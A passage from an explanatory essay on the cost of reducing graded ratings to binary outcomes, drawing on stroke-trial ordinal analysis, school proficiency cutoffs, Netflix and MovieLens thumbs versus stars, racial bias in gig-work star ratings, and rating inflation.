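Whitehead's factor for the trial's overall shares is only about 1.26. The rest of the difference probably comes from prognosis, which all these analyses adjusted for. Only 9% of the third of patients with the best prognosis had an unfavourable outcome, so the usual split was about as uneven for them as the 90/10 case in the first table. A threshold that splits a trial's patients evenly overall can therefore still be a poor one for many of them.

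A stroke trial of a blood pressure drug chose its ordinal analysis before the results were known. Murray, Sandset and colleagues (2011) report in *Efficiency gains resulting from the ordinal analysis of a functional outcome scale* that the gain over a two-way split was equivalent to more than doubling the sample. This gain is larger than Whitehead's factor gives for a fairly even split, and a single trial's gain depends partly on chance.

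*The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik van Zwet, 2026) summarizes a study by van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomized trials across medicine, taken from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. Two-thirds of the trials had a binary outcome and one-third had a numerical one. The trials with binary outcomes had more patients on average, but they had larger standard errors and produced significant results less often. The three statisticians conclude that researchers do enlarge their samples to make up for binary outcomes, but not by enough. The comparison can't isolate the effect of binarizing, because the two groups of trials studied different things and some outcomes, such as death, are binary to begin with.

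Practice has changed slowly. Of 42 stroke trials published between 2007 and mid-2014, 25 still used a two-way split and eight kept the full scale, according to *Analysis of the modified rankin scale in randomised controlled trials*. Nine of 16 published plans for later trials included an ordinal analysis.

### Easier to understand

People defend two-way outcomes mainly because they are easy to understand. Bath and colleagues give the example of an American trial in which alteplase reduced the share of patients who were dead or dependent by 13 percentage points and improved the Rankin score by one point. Most patients would find the first result more useful, and a common odds ratio would mean even less to them than the second.

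A second worry is that ordinal analysis counts changes that patients don't care about. *Research considerations for prospective studies of patients with coma* gives the example of moving from a vegetative state to severe disability, which may not improve life for the patient or the family. If so, a treatment could look successful by producing many such changes. A two-way split avoids this by counting only changes that cross the cutoff, but it also misses changes that patients may care about a great deal.

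The first worry is about how to present a result, and researchers can address it without discarding data in the analysis. In the example with a common odds ratio of 1.5, they can estimate the ratio from all the levels and then tell patients that treatment raises their chance of being independent from 40% to 50%. Bath and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of result. A commenter on van Zwet's post points out that a coach who has to decide whether a runner makes the team still uses a stopwatch that shows seconds, not just "fast" or "slow".

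Two-way outcomes can also be misleading. Researchers often call patients who pass a threshold "responders", which suggests that the treatment helped those patients. Some of them would have passed it without the treatment, and an ordinary trial can't identify which ones.

If only one threshold matters to patients, there is a good case for measuring it directly. *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials* (Selman and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to decide beforehand whether they want an overall odds ratio or the effect at particular thresholds, and to choose clinically meaningful thresholds.

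### When the effect varies along the scale

The proportional-odds assumption failed in eight of the 55 stroke comparisons and in the CRASH trial, where the drug had a larger effect on deaths than on other outcomes. When it fails, the common odds ratio is a kind of average of the odds ratios at the different thresholds. Roozenbeek and colleagues still consider it a fair summary, but recommend reporting the separate ratios as well.

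Even when the proportional-odds assumption fails, a two-way split is not usually the more powerful choice. McHugh and colleagues also simulated a treatment that prevented deaths but did not change the mix of outcomes among survivors. Roozenbeek and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, report that the ordinal analyses still had more power than a split between alive and dead, even though that split should suit such a treatment perfectly. In the simulations of *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025), splitting the scale at its first threshold beat the ordinal analyses in only one scenario. There are exceptions in real data, such as CRASH, where the split between alive and dead gave stronger evidence of harm than the proportional-odds model did. But researchers would have had to choose that split in advance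 to benefit from it safely.

The assumption matters much more when a treatment helps at one end of the scale and harms at the other. Julious and colleagues say that Whitehead's formula tolerates unequal odds ratios as long as they all favour the same treatment. Suppose an operation saves lives but leaves more of the survivors disabled:

| | Dead | Disabled | Good recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the operation | 30% | 30% | 40% |
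| With the operation | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The odds ratio for survival is 1.7, which favours the operation, and the odds ratio for a good recovery is 0.64, which counts against it. Averaging the two gives a figure close to 1, which would make the operation look ineffective. Splitting the outcomes in two gives a clear answer, but whether that answer favours the operation depends on where the threshold is set.

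Some measures avoid the proportional-odds assumption. *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) develops one that pairs each treated patient with an untreated one, then divides the chance that the treated patient did better by the chance that the untreated patient did. For the operation, these chances are 33% and 34%, leaving out ties, so the ratio is 0.97. This ratio validly summarizes who tends to do better, but it also hides the conflict. Readers can't judge from any single number whether saving ten lives is worth ten fewer good recoveries, so the researchers have to show the whole table.

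A treatment can also change the share of patients above a threshold by changing the spread of outcomes, even if the average stays the same. Another commenter on van Zwet's post gives an example in which two groups have the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2, so 31% of the first group and 40% of the second have a bad result. A trial with 443 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Van Zwet replies that whether to call such a finding spurious is partly a matter of opinion.

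### Gaps between groups of pupils

American schools faced the same ambiguity on a large scale after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, which set a goal of making every pupil "proficient" in reading and mathematics. States chose a proficiency mark on their tests and judged schools largely by the share of pupils above it. Statewide tests cover so many pupils that the overall figures have little sampling error. The main problem is bias, because differences between groups depend on where the mark is set.

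The statistician Paul Holland set out the basic argument in 2002 by comparing two ways to measure the gap between groups of pupils. One is to pick a score and subtract the shares of pupils above it. The other is to pick a percentile, such as the median, and subtract the groups' scores at that percentile. If one group's scores are the other's shifted up by a fixed amount, the second gap is the same at every percentile, but the first is large where many pupils score near the chosen mark and small where few do.

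Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Group A has a mean of 0.5 and group B has a mean of 0. Over a few years, every pupil's score rises by 0.5.

| Proficiency mark | A before and after | B before and after | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.0) | 31%, 50% | 16%, 31% | 15 points, 19 points |
| Low (−0.5) | 84%, 93% | 69%, 84% | 15 points, 9 points |

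Although the two groups made exactly the same progress in both states, a state with the high mark would report that the gap had widened, and a state with the low mark would report that it had narrowed. Ho (2008), in *The Problem with "Proficiency"*, argues that such distortions affect trends, gaps and changes in gaps, and that they are hard to predict or correct without other data. The Shanker Institute's *If Your Evidence Is Changes In Proficiency Rates* similarly criticises how officials used the figures. Arne Duncan, then US Secretary of Education, had cited rising proficiency rates as preliminary evidence that a federal grant programme for schools was working.

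When two groups' scores have the same spread, the choice of pass mark affects the size of the gap between their pass rates but not which group is ahead. When the spreads differ, it can also change which group is ahead. For example, school A, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, could have a lower pass rate than school B, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, if the pass mark is low enough.

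| Proficiency mark | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 98% |
| 0.67 | 63% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 4% |

School A has the higher average score, but school B has the higher pass rate if the pass mark is below 0.67. Few of B's pupils score far from its average, so nearly all of them pass when the mark is low and hardly any pass when it is high.

Converting each share back into a distance from the mark, as in the previous section, undoes the distortion in the first example. Both marks then give a gap of 0.5 before and after the improvement. The conversion fails for the two schools because it assumes equal spreads. It puts B ahead by 1.0 with the low mark and A ahead by 1.25 with the high mark.

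A proficiency rate can still be the right measure if the mark corresponds to something pupils need, such as reading well enough to follow written instructions. Eduwonkette (2008), in *When Measuring Achievement Gaps, Beware the Proficiency Trap*, distinguishes the view that achievement affects pupils' lives through the skills they have from the view that it does so through how they compare with other people. A mark tied to a real skill suits the first view but is a poor guide to the second, because a gap in proficiency can close while the gap in scores stays as wide as before.

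A pass mark can also change how schools teach. In *Beyond the Bubble*, Ho describes growing evidence that proficiency targets led schools to concentrate their teaching on pupils just below the mark, who then made disproportionate gains. A school gets the same credit for any improvement that crosses the mark, however large, and none for helping a pupil who remains far below it.

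## Film ratings with stars and with thumbs

Medical researchers and school systems can reduce their results to two categories afterwards, but a film site has to choose its scale before collecting ratings. Viewers may use a ten-level scale to report real differences in how much they enjoyed films. They may also waver between a 7 and an 8 and pick almost at random, in which case the site would lose little by offering thumbs instead.

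### Rating the same film twice

Kluver and colleagues tried to measure how much information a film rating gives about the viewer's preference. Their method, described in the first section, estimates a minimum for this amount from two ratings that the same person gives the same film. It assumes that the person's preference stays the same and is the only thing that connects the two ratings.

If the first assumption fails, the estimate can be too high. A viewer who remembers giving a film a 7 may repeat it to be consistent, which makes her two ratings agree more closely than her preference alone would. A change of taste between the two ratings is less of a problem, because it reduces agreement and lowers the estimate, which remains a valid minimum.

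The obvious experiment is to give different groups different scales and have everyone rate the same films again later. Kluver and colleagues had not run it when they presented their work in 2012. They used older data from *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003), a study of people who used the film recommendation site MovieLens. Cena, Gena and colleagues (2017), in *How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems*, describe what the participants did. They had already rated the films with five stars, and they rated some of them again with thumbs, others from −3 to +3 without a zero, and others with half-stars from 0.5 to 5. The slides of Kluver and colleagues' talk give these estimates:

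| Scale | Most bits a rating could carry | Estimated minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs (2 levels) | 1.00 | 0.423 |
| −3 to +3 without zero (6 levels) | 2.58 | 0.825 |
| Half-stars (10 levels) | 3.32 | 0.813 |

Going from two levels to six nearly doubles the estimate, so viewers seem to use the extra levels to express real differences. Going from six to ten doesn't increase it further, but the data may understate how much information half-stars carry. If the first rating in each pair had only five levels, the pair can't share more information than a five-star rating carries, even if half-stars carry more.

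Cena and colleagues summarize similar evidence from survey research, a study in which Preston and Colman compared scales with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. Ratings on the scales with two, three or four points were the least reliable and the worst at distinguishing between the items rated, although people found those scales quicker to use.

These estimates are minimums, and the true figures could be quite a bit higher. Suppose every viewer either likes or dislikes each film, with likes and dislikes equally common, and presses the wrong thumb 7.4% of the time. If their opinions don't change, two thumbs from the same viewer on the same film disagree 13.7% of the time and share 0.42 bits. Each thumb, however, carries 0.62 bits about whether the viewer likes the film. The first figure is lower because it compares two ratings that both contain errors. The true figures may exceed the minimums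 by different amounts on different scales, so the ratio between the estimates in the table is only a rough guide.

### Bits per second

Finer scales might also take longer to use. Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, timed 348 people as they rated films and product reviews in an online survey. Each person used four scales, and together they gave 12,847 ratings. The times below are for films only, and the other two columns combine films and product reviews.

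| Scale | Seconds per film shown | Share of items rated | Satisfaction with the scale (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | 3.91 | 73.9% | 3.48 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 69.5% | 4.17 |
| 100-point slider | 5.13 | 67.9% | 2.56 |

The fourth scale had only a "like" button, and people took 3.12 seconds per film with it. Thumbs were less than 5% faster than stars, and the difference across films and reviews was not statistically significant. Sparling and Sen suggest that people first recall the film or read the review, then choose a rating. If so, a simpler scale shortens only the second step.

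Kluver and colleagues combined these timings with their own estimates. Dividing 0.423 bits by 3.91 seconds gives 0.108 bits per second for thumbs. For ten levels they report 0.188 bits per second, which implies about 4.33 seconds per rating. Sparling and Sen didn't time a ten-level scale, but interpolating logarithmically between their times for five stars and for the slider gives almost exactly this time. Kluver and colleagues also conclude in the abstract of their published paper, without giving the figures, that thumbs take less time but provide less predictive value.

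The times are also per film shown, and people skipped 44% of the films, mostly because they hadn't seen them, so a completed rating took longer than the times in the table. This lowers the bits per second for every scale but probably has much less effect on how the scales compare.

On these figures, half-stars yield about 74% more bits per minute of rating time than thumbs. Most sites care more about how many ratings they collect than about how long users spend rating. By that measure, it takes 0.813 / 0.423, or about 1.9, thumbs to match the information in one ten-level rating.

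This is only approximate, because the information in different ratings overlaps. In the example with settled likes and dislikes, two thumbs from the same viewer on the same film carry 0.82 bits together, not 1.24 (twice 0.62). Thumbs on different films overlap too, though usually less. If a viewer has liked five superhero films, a thumbs up on the sixth is easy to guess. Graded ratings of similar films also overlap, so it is hard to tell whether the real break-even point is above or below 1.9. That depends on where the extra thumbs come from, because a thumb from someone who had never rated anything helps a recommender system far more than another thumb from a viewer whose tastes are already clear from earlier ratings.

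### Netflix drops its stars

In April 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reports that ratings activity tripled in tests (a 200% increase). Variety reported from a March 2017 press briefing that the company had tried the new buttons on hundreds of thousands of members in 2016, but Liedtke (2017), in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away*, puts the number at millions of subscribers over the previous year.

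Three times as many ratings is well above the break-even point of 1.9. At 0.423 bits each, three thumbs ratings would carry up to 1.27 bits, compared with roughly 0.8 for one graded rating. If the two sets of figures apply to the same kind of viewer, Netflix gained information by switching to thumbs.

It's much less clear that the number of levels caused the increase. Netflix's explanation is that many members misunderstood the stars. Star ratings on shopping and review sites contribute to a public average, so members thought they were reviewing films for other people. Netflix was using their ratings to personalize their suggestions, and the stars next to a film were a prediction for that member. When members saw thumbs, they understood that they were teaching the system their tastes. Netflix also replaced the displayed stars with a "% Match" score. A five-star scale with a clearer explanation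 might have brought in many of the same extra ratings.

Sparling and Sen's survey gives some idea of how having fewer levels, by itself, affects the number of items people rate. Participants rated 73.9% of items when using thumbs and 69.5% when using stars, a relative increase of only 6%. That probably understates the effect on an ordinary site, because participants had agreed to take part in a survey about rating and earned points for it, but 6% is still far below 200%.

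Netflix announced how many ratings it received but not whether its recommendations improved. It also didn't report whether the new ratings came from first-time raters or from members who already rated a lot. Merging rating levels may also have affected the recommendations. According to Liedtke, the stars stood for "hated", "didn't like", "liked", "really liked" and "loved", so a thumbs up combined three levels that Netflix could previously tell apart.

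By then Netflix relied less on ratings of any kind. It had collected more than 10 billion star ratings, but Todd Yellin, its vice president of product, told reporters that what people watch had become a more important signal. Members gave five stars to documentaries and three to silly films, but watched the silly films more often. Star ratings were therefore a biased predictor of what people would watch, and collecting more of them would not have removed the bias. Thumbs may have the same problem, since a viewer can give a thumbs up to a documentary he admires and never watch another.

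Five years later, in 2022, Netflix added a third level, "Double Thumbs Up", for films and series that members love. Netflix's *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* explained that feelings "can go beyond a simple like or dislike". The new level splits the thumbs-up group, which is a sensible place to add one if most thumbs are up, because the clinical trial formula in the previous section suggests that an extra level adds most when it divides the largest group.

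YouTube had moved from stars to thumbs earlier, for a different reason. Sparling and Sen note that only 5% of ratings there were two, three or four stars. Most people were already giving either one star or five, so the change lost little detail.

### Predicting thumbs that nobody has given

A film site uses ratings mainly to predict how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. The ratings can be arranged in a huge table with a row for each viewer and a column for each film, where nearly all the cells are empty. Filling in the empty cells is called matrix completion. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) shows how to do this when each known cell contains only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

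The method assumes that a small number of tastes explains most opinions. Each film has *r* numbers that describe it, such as how much action and how much humour it contains, and each viewer has *r* matching numbers for how much he or she likes those things. The latent score of a film for a viewer is

*s* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ᵣ*b*ᵣ

where the *a*'s belong to the viewer and the *b*'s to the film. A table of scores with this structure has rank *r*. Nobody has to name the tastes or measure them, because the method finds them from the ratings. The rest is the same as in the first section, with the threshold at 0 and symmetric noise:

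P(thumbs up) = F(*s*)

Suppose a film has values of 1.5 for action and 0.5 for humour, and a viewer has values of 1 for action and −1 for humour. The score is 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, and with logistic noise the chance of a thumbs up is 73%.

The site then looks for the table of scores that makes the observed thumbs most likely, by maximizing the sum of log F(*s*) over the thumbs up and log(1 − F(*s*)) over the thumbs down. Without a further restriction, each cell's score could be set independently, and the observed thumbs would provide no information about the empty cells. Requiring the table to have low rank would solve this, but it makes the best table very hard to compute. Davenport and colleagues instead limit the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the scores. They also limit how large any single score can be. With logistic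 or normal noise, the problem is then convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one.

The low rank greatly reduces the number of thumbs the site needs. A table of 1,000 viewers and 1,000 films has a million scores, but if five tastes explain them, about 10,000 numbers determine them all. Davenport and colleagues proved that the number of thumbs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of tastes times the number of viewers or films, as does the count of numbers that determine the scores.

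The method works only if ratings are noisy, as with the average opinion in the second section. Suppose there is a single taste and no noise, and the site has a thumb for every cell. Each thumb shows only whether *a* and *b* have the same sign. A film with *b* = 0.1 gets the same thumbs as one with *b* = 10, so the site can't tell a slightly funny film from a hilarious one.

Davenport and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, thumbs can recover the scores with the same order of accuracy as noisy measurements on a continuous scale. This result ignores constant multipliers, so a site may still need 1.57 times as many thumbs as continuous ratings, or more. *A Max-Norm Constrained Minimization Approach to 1-Bit Matrix Completion* (2013) mentions evidence from research on signals for a stronger claim, that one bit per measurement can be the best use of a fixed number of bits when measurements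 are very noisy. This is important for a sensor that can transmit only a limited number of bits. A thousand bits can encode 1,000 thumbs or about 430 five-star ratings. But a viewer's effort doesn't grow in proportion to the number of bits. In Sparling and Sen's timings, a five-level rating took hardly any longer than a two-level one.

### How thumbs beat stars on MovieLens

Davenport and colleagues also tried their method on real film ratings from 1 to 5 stars. They reduced each rating to a single bit for their own method and gave a standard matrix completion method the original ratings. Their own method made significantly better predictions.

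This doesn't necessarily contradict the data-processing rule. The bits were computed from the stars and can't contain more information about anyone's taste, but the two methods also used their data differently. The standard method treats a rating as a measurement, with some error, of a score on a continuous scale, so it takes five stars to mean a score of about 5. Davenport and colleagues point out that the viewer's real opinion could be a 6, a 7 or a 10 if the scale went that high.

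A science fiction fan might give five stars to the best film in the genre when a model predicts a score of 7 from her other ratings. A standard method that minimizes squared error gives this prediction a penalty of (7 − 5)² = 4, the same as for a prediction of 3. To reduce the penalty, the method lowers its estimate of how much she likes science fiction or of how good the film is, which makes its predictions for other films worse. A one-bit method with logistic noise and a threshold at 3.5 receives only a thumbs up. Its penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to a thumbs up, is 0.03 for a prediction of 7 and 0.97 for a prediction of 3.

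The experiment therefore compares two statistical methods as well as two kinds of data. It shows that a good model of thumbs can beat a poor model of stars. A natural comparison would be with ordinal regression using the same low-rank table of scores, which keeps all five levels and puts no upper limit on the score behind a five-star rating. *1-Bit Matrix Completion under Exact Low-Rank Constraint* (2015) similarly concludes from this work that existing methods can treat discrete ratings as continuous but can perform better when they treat them as discrete.

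The purpose of the prediction also matters. A method fitted to thumbs directly targets whether a viewer will like a film. But finding the film she will love most requires separating good films from excellent ones, and reducing ratings to one bit removes the most direct evidence of that difference.

### Fewer levels or fewer ratings

Peska and Balcar (2022), in *The Effect of Feedback Granularity on Recommender Systems Performance*, tested the trade-off between the detail and the quantity of ratings. They took ratings from MovieLens and from LibraryThing, a site for book lovers, and converted them to coarser scales by rescaling them proportionally and rounding. To imitate people who are less willing to use a complicated scale, they also deleted ratings at random, keeping between 95% and 50% of them. They ran four common recommendation algorithms on each version and measured, among other things,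 how high each algorithm ranked the items people liked.

Peska and Balcar found that some of the algorithms did slightly better with finer ratings, but in most cases losing even a small share of the ratings did more harm than making the scale coarser. They conclude that big sites are right to prefer simple scales that attract more ratings.

This result is much better for coarse ratings than the break-even point of 1.9. Part of the reason may be that a recommender filling a list of ten suggestions mostly has to avoid films the viewer wouldn't like, and a thumb is enough for that. Peska and Balcar offer two other explanations. Most of the ratings fell on a few popular levels, so merging levels changed less than it would have if people had used the scale evenly. The algorithms also seemed able to tell liked items from irrelevant ones, but not from loved ones, even with the full ratings. If so,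 the extra levels may contain information that these algorithms fail to use, just as the standard method failed to use it in Davenport and colleagues' test.

Kluver and colleagues got a less favourable result for coarse ratings from Jester, a collection of joke ratings. They varied the scales of both the ratings a recommender received and the predictions it displayed, and measured how many bits of information the predictions carried about people's ratings. The scale of the incoming ratings limited how informative the predictions could be, however finely the system displayed them. Predictions were most informative with ten-point ratings. Like Peska and Balcar, they converted existing ratings, so neither experiment shows how people would behave if they could rate only with thumbs.

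Cena and colleagues report that the MovieLens users gave higher average ratings with thumbs than with stars, after adjusting for scale length. In an earlier experiment by Cena's group, people rated the same item on several scales, and 40% of the ratings differed considerably from what a proportional conversion would predict. A site that converts old stars into thumbs with a fixed cutoff will therefore assign some viewers thumbs they would not have chosen.

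Cena and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Vaz and others that seems to favour coarse ratings even more strongly. When the researchers merged five rating levels into "dislike", "neutral" and "like", an algorithm predicted the ratings with a smaller average error. The suggested reason is that people's general likes and dislikes are more stable than their finer judgments. But predictions on a three-point scale can be wrong by at most two levels, compared with four on a five-point scale. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the average error would shrink even if the predictions were no better.

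More ratings help least when a site wants a precise order of films that are close in quality. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study whether coarse ratings can produce such a ranking when nobody knows the users' thresholds. For example, suppose all viewers agree on the quality of 100 films, evenly spaced from worst to best, and each viewer gives a thumbs up to every film above a personal threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly over the same range, only about one viewer in 100 has a threshold between any two neighbouring films. The other 99 give both films the same thumb, so only that one viewer's ratings show which is better, and the site can't identify that viewer in advance. If the site asked for a direct comparison instead, any viewer who had seen both films could answer.

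## Customer ratings in home repair and freelance markets

Evidence from online labour markets suggests that the opinions people report depend on the rating options they see. Most of the experiments on coarser film ratings merged existing star ratings, which assumes that the options make no difference. Customers who rate a plumber or a freelance programmer can affect that person's income, and their answers depend on the wording of the question and who will see the rating, as well as on the number of levels.

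### A switch from stars to thumbs

A home-repair platform in the United States and Canada had customers rate each job from one to five stars, then switched to thumbs up or thumbs down without announcing the change. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles studied the effects in a 2025 *Nature* article, which they also explain in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* on Springer Nature Communities. They analysed 100,759 completed jobs and 69,971 ratings, according to Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system*.

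When customers rated workers with stars, white workers averaged 4.79 and non-white workers 4.72. White workers received five stars 86.9% of the time and non-white workers 83.4%, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*. The platform used each worker's average rating to set their share of the revenue from later jobs, and a drop of a tenth of a star or less could move them into a lower pay bracket. Because of the 0.07-star gap, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

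The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* reports that after the switch to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, white and non-white workers both received a thumbs up about 95% of the time and the pay gap closed. Workers who joined after the switch earned the same for the same job, whatever their race. ScienceBlog's *Star Ratings Cost Non-White Workers 9¢ on the Dollar* adds that the pay of non-white workers already on the platform rose to match white workers' pay.

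Customers and workers could not prepare for the switch because it was sudden. The white workers also provide a comparison, since ratings would have risen for both groups if customers had just become happier with everyone at around the same time. But the platform changed the question as well as the number of rating levels, by asking customers to use the thumb to show whether they would hire the contractor again. The study also included only male workers.

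The platform's records alone can't establish that the original gap came from prejudice, because a coarser scale would also hide a real difference in quality. Botelho and colleagues therefore ran preregistered online experiments in which people rated identical work by white or non-white workers. Racial bias was stronger with five stars than with thumbs. Participants with "modern racist" beliefs, which the researchers describe as a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality, were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings when using stars. These beliefs had less influence on thumbs ratings.

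According to the researchers, a four-star rating lets a customer mark a worker down and still feel they gave a good rating. A customer who has to choose between a thumbs up and a thumbs down will find it much harder to justify a thumbs down for good work.

GroupLens' *Simulation experiments on the absence of ratings bias in reputation systems* describes a 2018 study that did not find the race and gender bias its researchers expected in five-star ratings of gig workers. Botelho and colleagues argue that people in online studies often guess the purpose and hide their prejudices, and that small samples can miss a small bias. Both points could explain why some experiments find bias in star ratings and others do not, but the first is also a reason for caution about Botelho and colleagues' own experiments.

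### Whether the gap has gone or is only out of sight

Customers may have stopped judging non-white workers more harshly, or they may still do so, but too slightly to turn a thumbs up into a thumbs down. Moving a threshold can shrink the gap between two groups even when the groups themselves don't change, as with pass marks in schools.

The ordered probit from the first section gives a rough idea of how much of the change this could explain. If opinions of white and non-white workers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the five-star shares imply that the average opinion is 1.12 standard deviations above the five-star threshold for white workers and 0.97 above it for non-white workers, a difference of 0.15. Franklin reports that 95.9% of thumbs ratings were positive for white workers and 95.4% for non-white workers. The article doesn't make clear whether these figures come from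 the platform or the experiments, but they are consistent with the platform's figure of about 95%.

If the difference in opinion had stayed at 0.15 standard deviations and white workers received 95.9% thumbs up, non-white workers would have received 94.4%. The more lenient threshold alone would have reduced the gap from 3.5 percentage points to 1.5. The rest of the fall, from 1.5 points to 0.5, could come from a change in how customers judge workers, from chance, or from opinions that don't follow this model. For example, customers might mark non-white workers down only when choosing between four and five stars, in which case they would still give a thumbs up and the bias would not appear in the thumbs ratings.

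Researchers would also need more data to detect a gap of 1.5 points: about 3,100 independent ratings of each group for an 80% chance, compared with about 1,600 for the original gap. The study had enough ratings in total, but its chance of detecting a remaining gap depends on how many of them were thumbs-up or thumbs-down and how many different workers received them.

One of the experiments suggests that how people think about the rating also matters. Some participants used the five-star scale but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Among participants with stronger modern racist beliefs, those given this instruction rated non-white workers more favourably than those who used the same scale without it. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, DeCelles calls this the project's most interesting discovery.

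It rules out the number of buttons as the only cause. But it doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the instruction may also have moved the threshold for five stars. A participant thinking only about good and bad may give five stars to any good job, even one she considers slightly worse than another.

Which explanation is right does not affect pay based on ratings, because the platform pays according to the thumbs it records. It matters more for work that depends directly on customers' opinions, because a customer who gives a thumbs up but still thinks a little less of a worker may choose someone else next time.

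### How much the stars were telling the platform

Franklin reports that, according to the researchers, thumbs lose little of the detail in star ratings because about 85% of those ratings were already five stars.

This would be a good argument for recording only whether a customer gave five stars, but about 95% of customers on this platform gave a thumbs up, so the threshold for a thumbs up was much lower than for five stars. If opinions stayed the same, about two-thirds of the customers who would have given fewer than five stars gave a thumbs up instead. The switch therefore removed the distinction between four and five stars, which had provided most of the information.

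The efficiency formula for bins from the second section shows the size of the loss. Suppose 85% of customers would give five stars, 10% four, and 5% three or fewer. If the lowest ratings average two stars, the overall average is 4.75, between the averages of the two groups of workers. With normally distributed opinions, the figures are:

| What the platform records | Relative efficiency | Ratings needed to match 1,000 star ratings |
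|---|---|---|
| Five stars, four, or three and fewer | 45% | 1,000 |
| Five stars or not | 43% | 1,050 |
| Thumbs, with 95% up | 22% | 1,990 |

Reducing the ratings to "five stars or not" would have lost almost no information, but with lenient thumbs-up ratings, it takes twice as many to provide the same information. A busy contractor can make up for this over time. A new contractor with ten ratings can't, and if 95% of his customers are satisfied, there is a 60% chance that all ten will be thumbs up.

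These figures are based on the assumption that every difference of opinion is useful to the platform. In their Springer Nature Communities post, Botelho and colleagues argue that customers don't agree on what the stars mean and often can't judge small differences in quality. If the choice between four and five stars mostly reflects how strict a customer is, or the worker's race, the loss of useful information is smaller than the table suggests. They also propose asking several specific yes-or-no questions when a platform needs more detail. A customer could say whether the plumber arrived on time, fixed the leak and left the place clean, and the number of yes answers would be a graded score with clearer levels than stars.

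### Why ratings creep upwards

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found that the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years in a large online market where employers hire freelancers for programming, design and data entry. Average ratings also rose in all four of the other marketplaces for which they obtained data.

Freelancers might have improved, so the three researchers looked for a second measure of how satisfied employers were. They trained a model to predict stars from the text of reviews from a short early period, then applied it to later reviews to estimate how many stars the same text would have earned under the earlier standards. The predicted ratings rose much less than the actual ones, and more than half of the increase in actual ratings came from lower standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of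 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The thresholds between levels had moved down, which makes old and new ratings hard to compare however many there are.

The marketplace had also begun asking employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. In the months when the marketplace collected both measures from the same employers, the private scores fell while the public ones rose.

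Filippas and colleagues attribute the inflation to the harm a bad rating does. Employers are reluctant to damage a freelancer's prospects, or fear that the freelancer will complain, so they give a higher rating than they think the work deserves. As high ratings become normal, a four-star rating does more damage than it used to, and employers become reluctant to give even that.

It became possible to test this after ten months, when the platform began showing future employers each freelancer's average private score. The average combined several employers' answers, so the freelancer usually couldn't tell who had said what. The private scores started rising immediately, though the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the rise, because the individual answers were still hidden. The more likely reason is that employers didn't want to hurt the freelancers.

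Ratings on simple scales can be inflated too. The researchers cite eBay figures in which the median seller had 100% positive feedback and a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%. The home-repair thumbs rating, which affected workers' pay, used nearly the same question as the private rating on the freelance market, but only about 5% of the answers were negative. The two markets differ in many ways, so the comparison is loose, but some customers who gave a thumbs up may not have wanted to hire the contractor again.

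### Asking a stricter question

Platforms can counter rating inflation by changing what each answer means. Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems*, argue that most platforms ask vague questions, which nearly everyone answers positively.

A binary question can be strict or lenient. Few customers would say yes to "Was this the best repair you've ever had?", and nearly all would say yes to "Was it better than the worst?" Garg and Johari describe a question by a function β(*q*), the chance that a worker of quality *q* gets a thumbs up, with *q* running from 0 for the worst worker to 1 for the best. The platform can't observe *q*, so it ranks workers by their share of thumbs up. As long as β rises with quality, enough ratings will produce the right order, and the choice of question determines how quickly the platform finds that order.

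Suppose two workers have a thumbs-up chance of *a* and *b* and each has received *k* ratings. The chance that the platform ranks them in the wrong order shrinks roughly like e^(−*rk*), where the learning rate *r* is

*r*(*a*, *b*) = −2 log [ √(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)) ]

If *a* and *b* are equal, the bracket is 1 and the rate is zero, because no number of ratings can separate the workers. As the two chances move apart, the bracket shrinks and the rate rises. When the platform ranks more than two workers, the pair with the lowest rate eventually accounts for nearly all the mistakes, so the best question makes the lowest rate as high as possible.

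Garg and Johari give an example with three items, of which the best gets a thumbs up 50% of the time and the worst 10%. The middle one has to be somewhere in between, and 30% seems the natural choice. The formula gives these rates:

| Thumbs up for the middle item | Rate for best and middle | Rate for middle and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.0001 | 0.213 |
| 30% | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| 27.6% | 0.054 | 0.054 |

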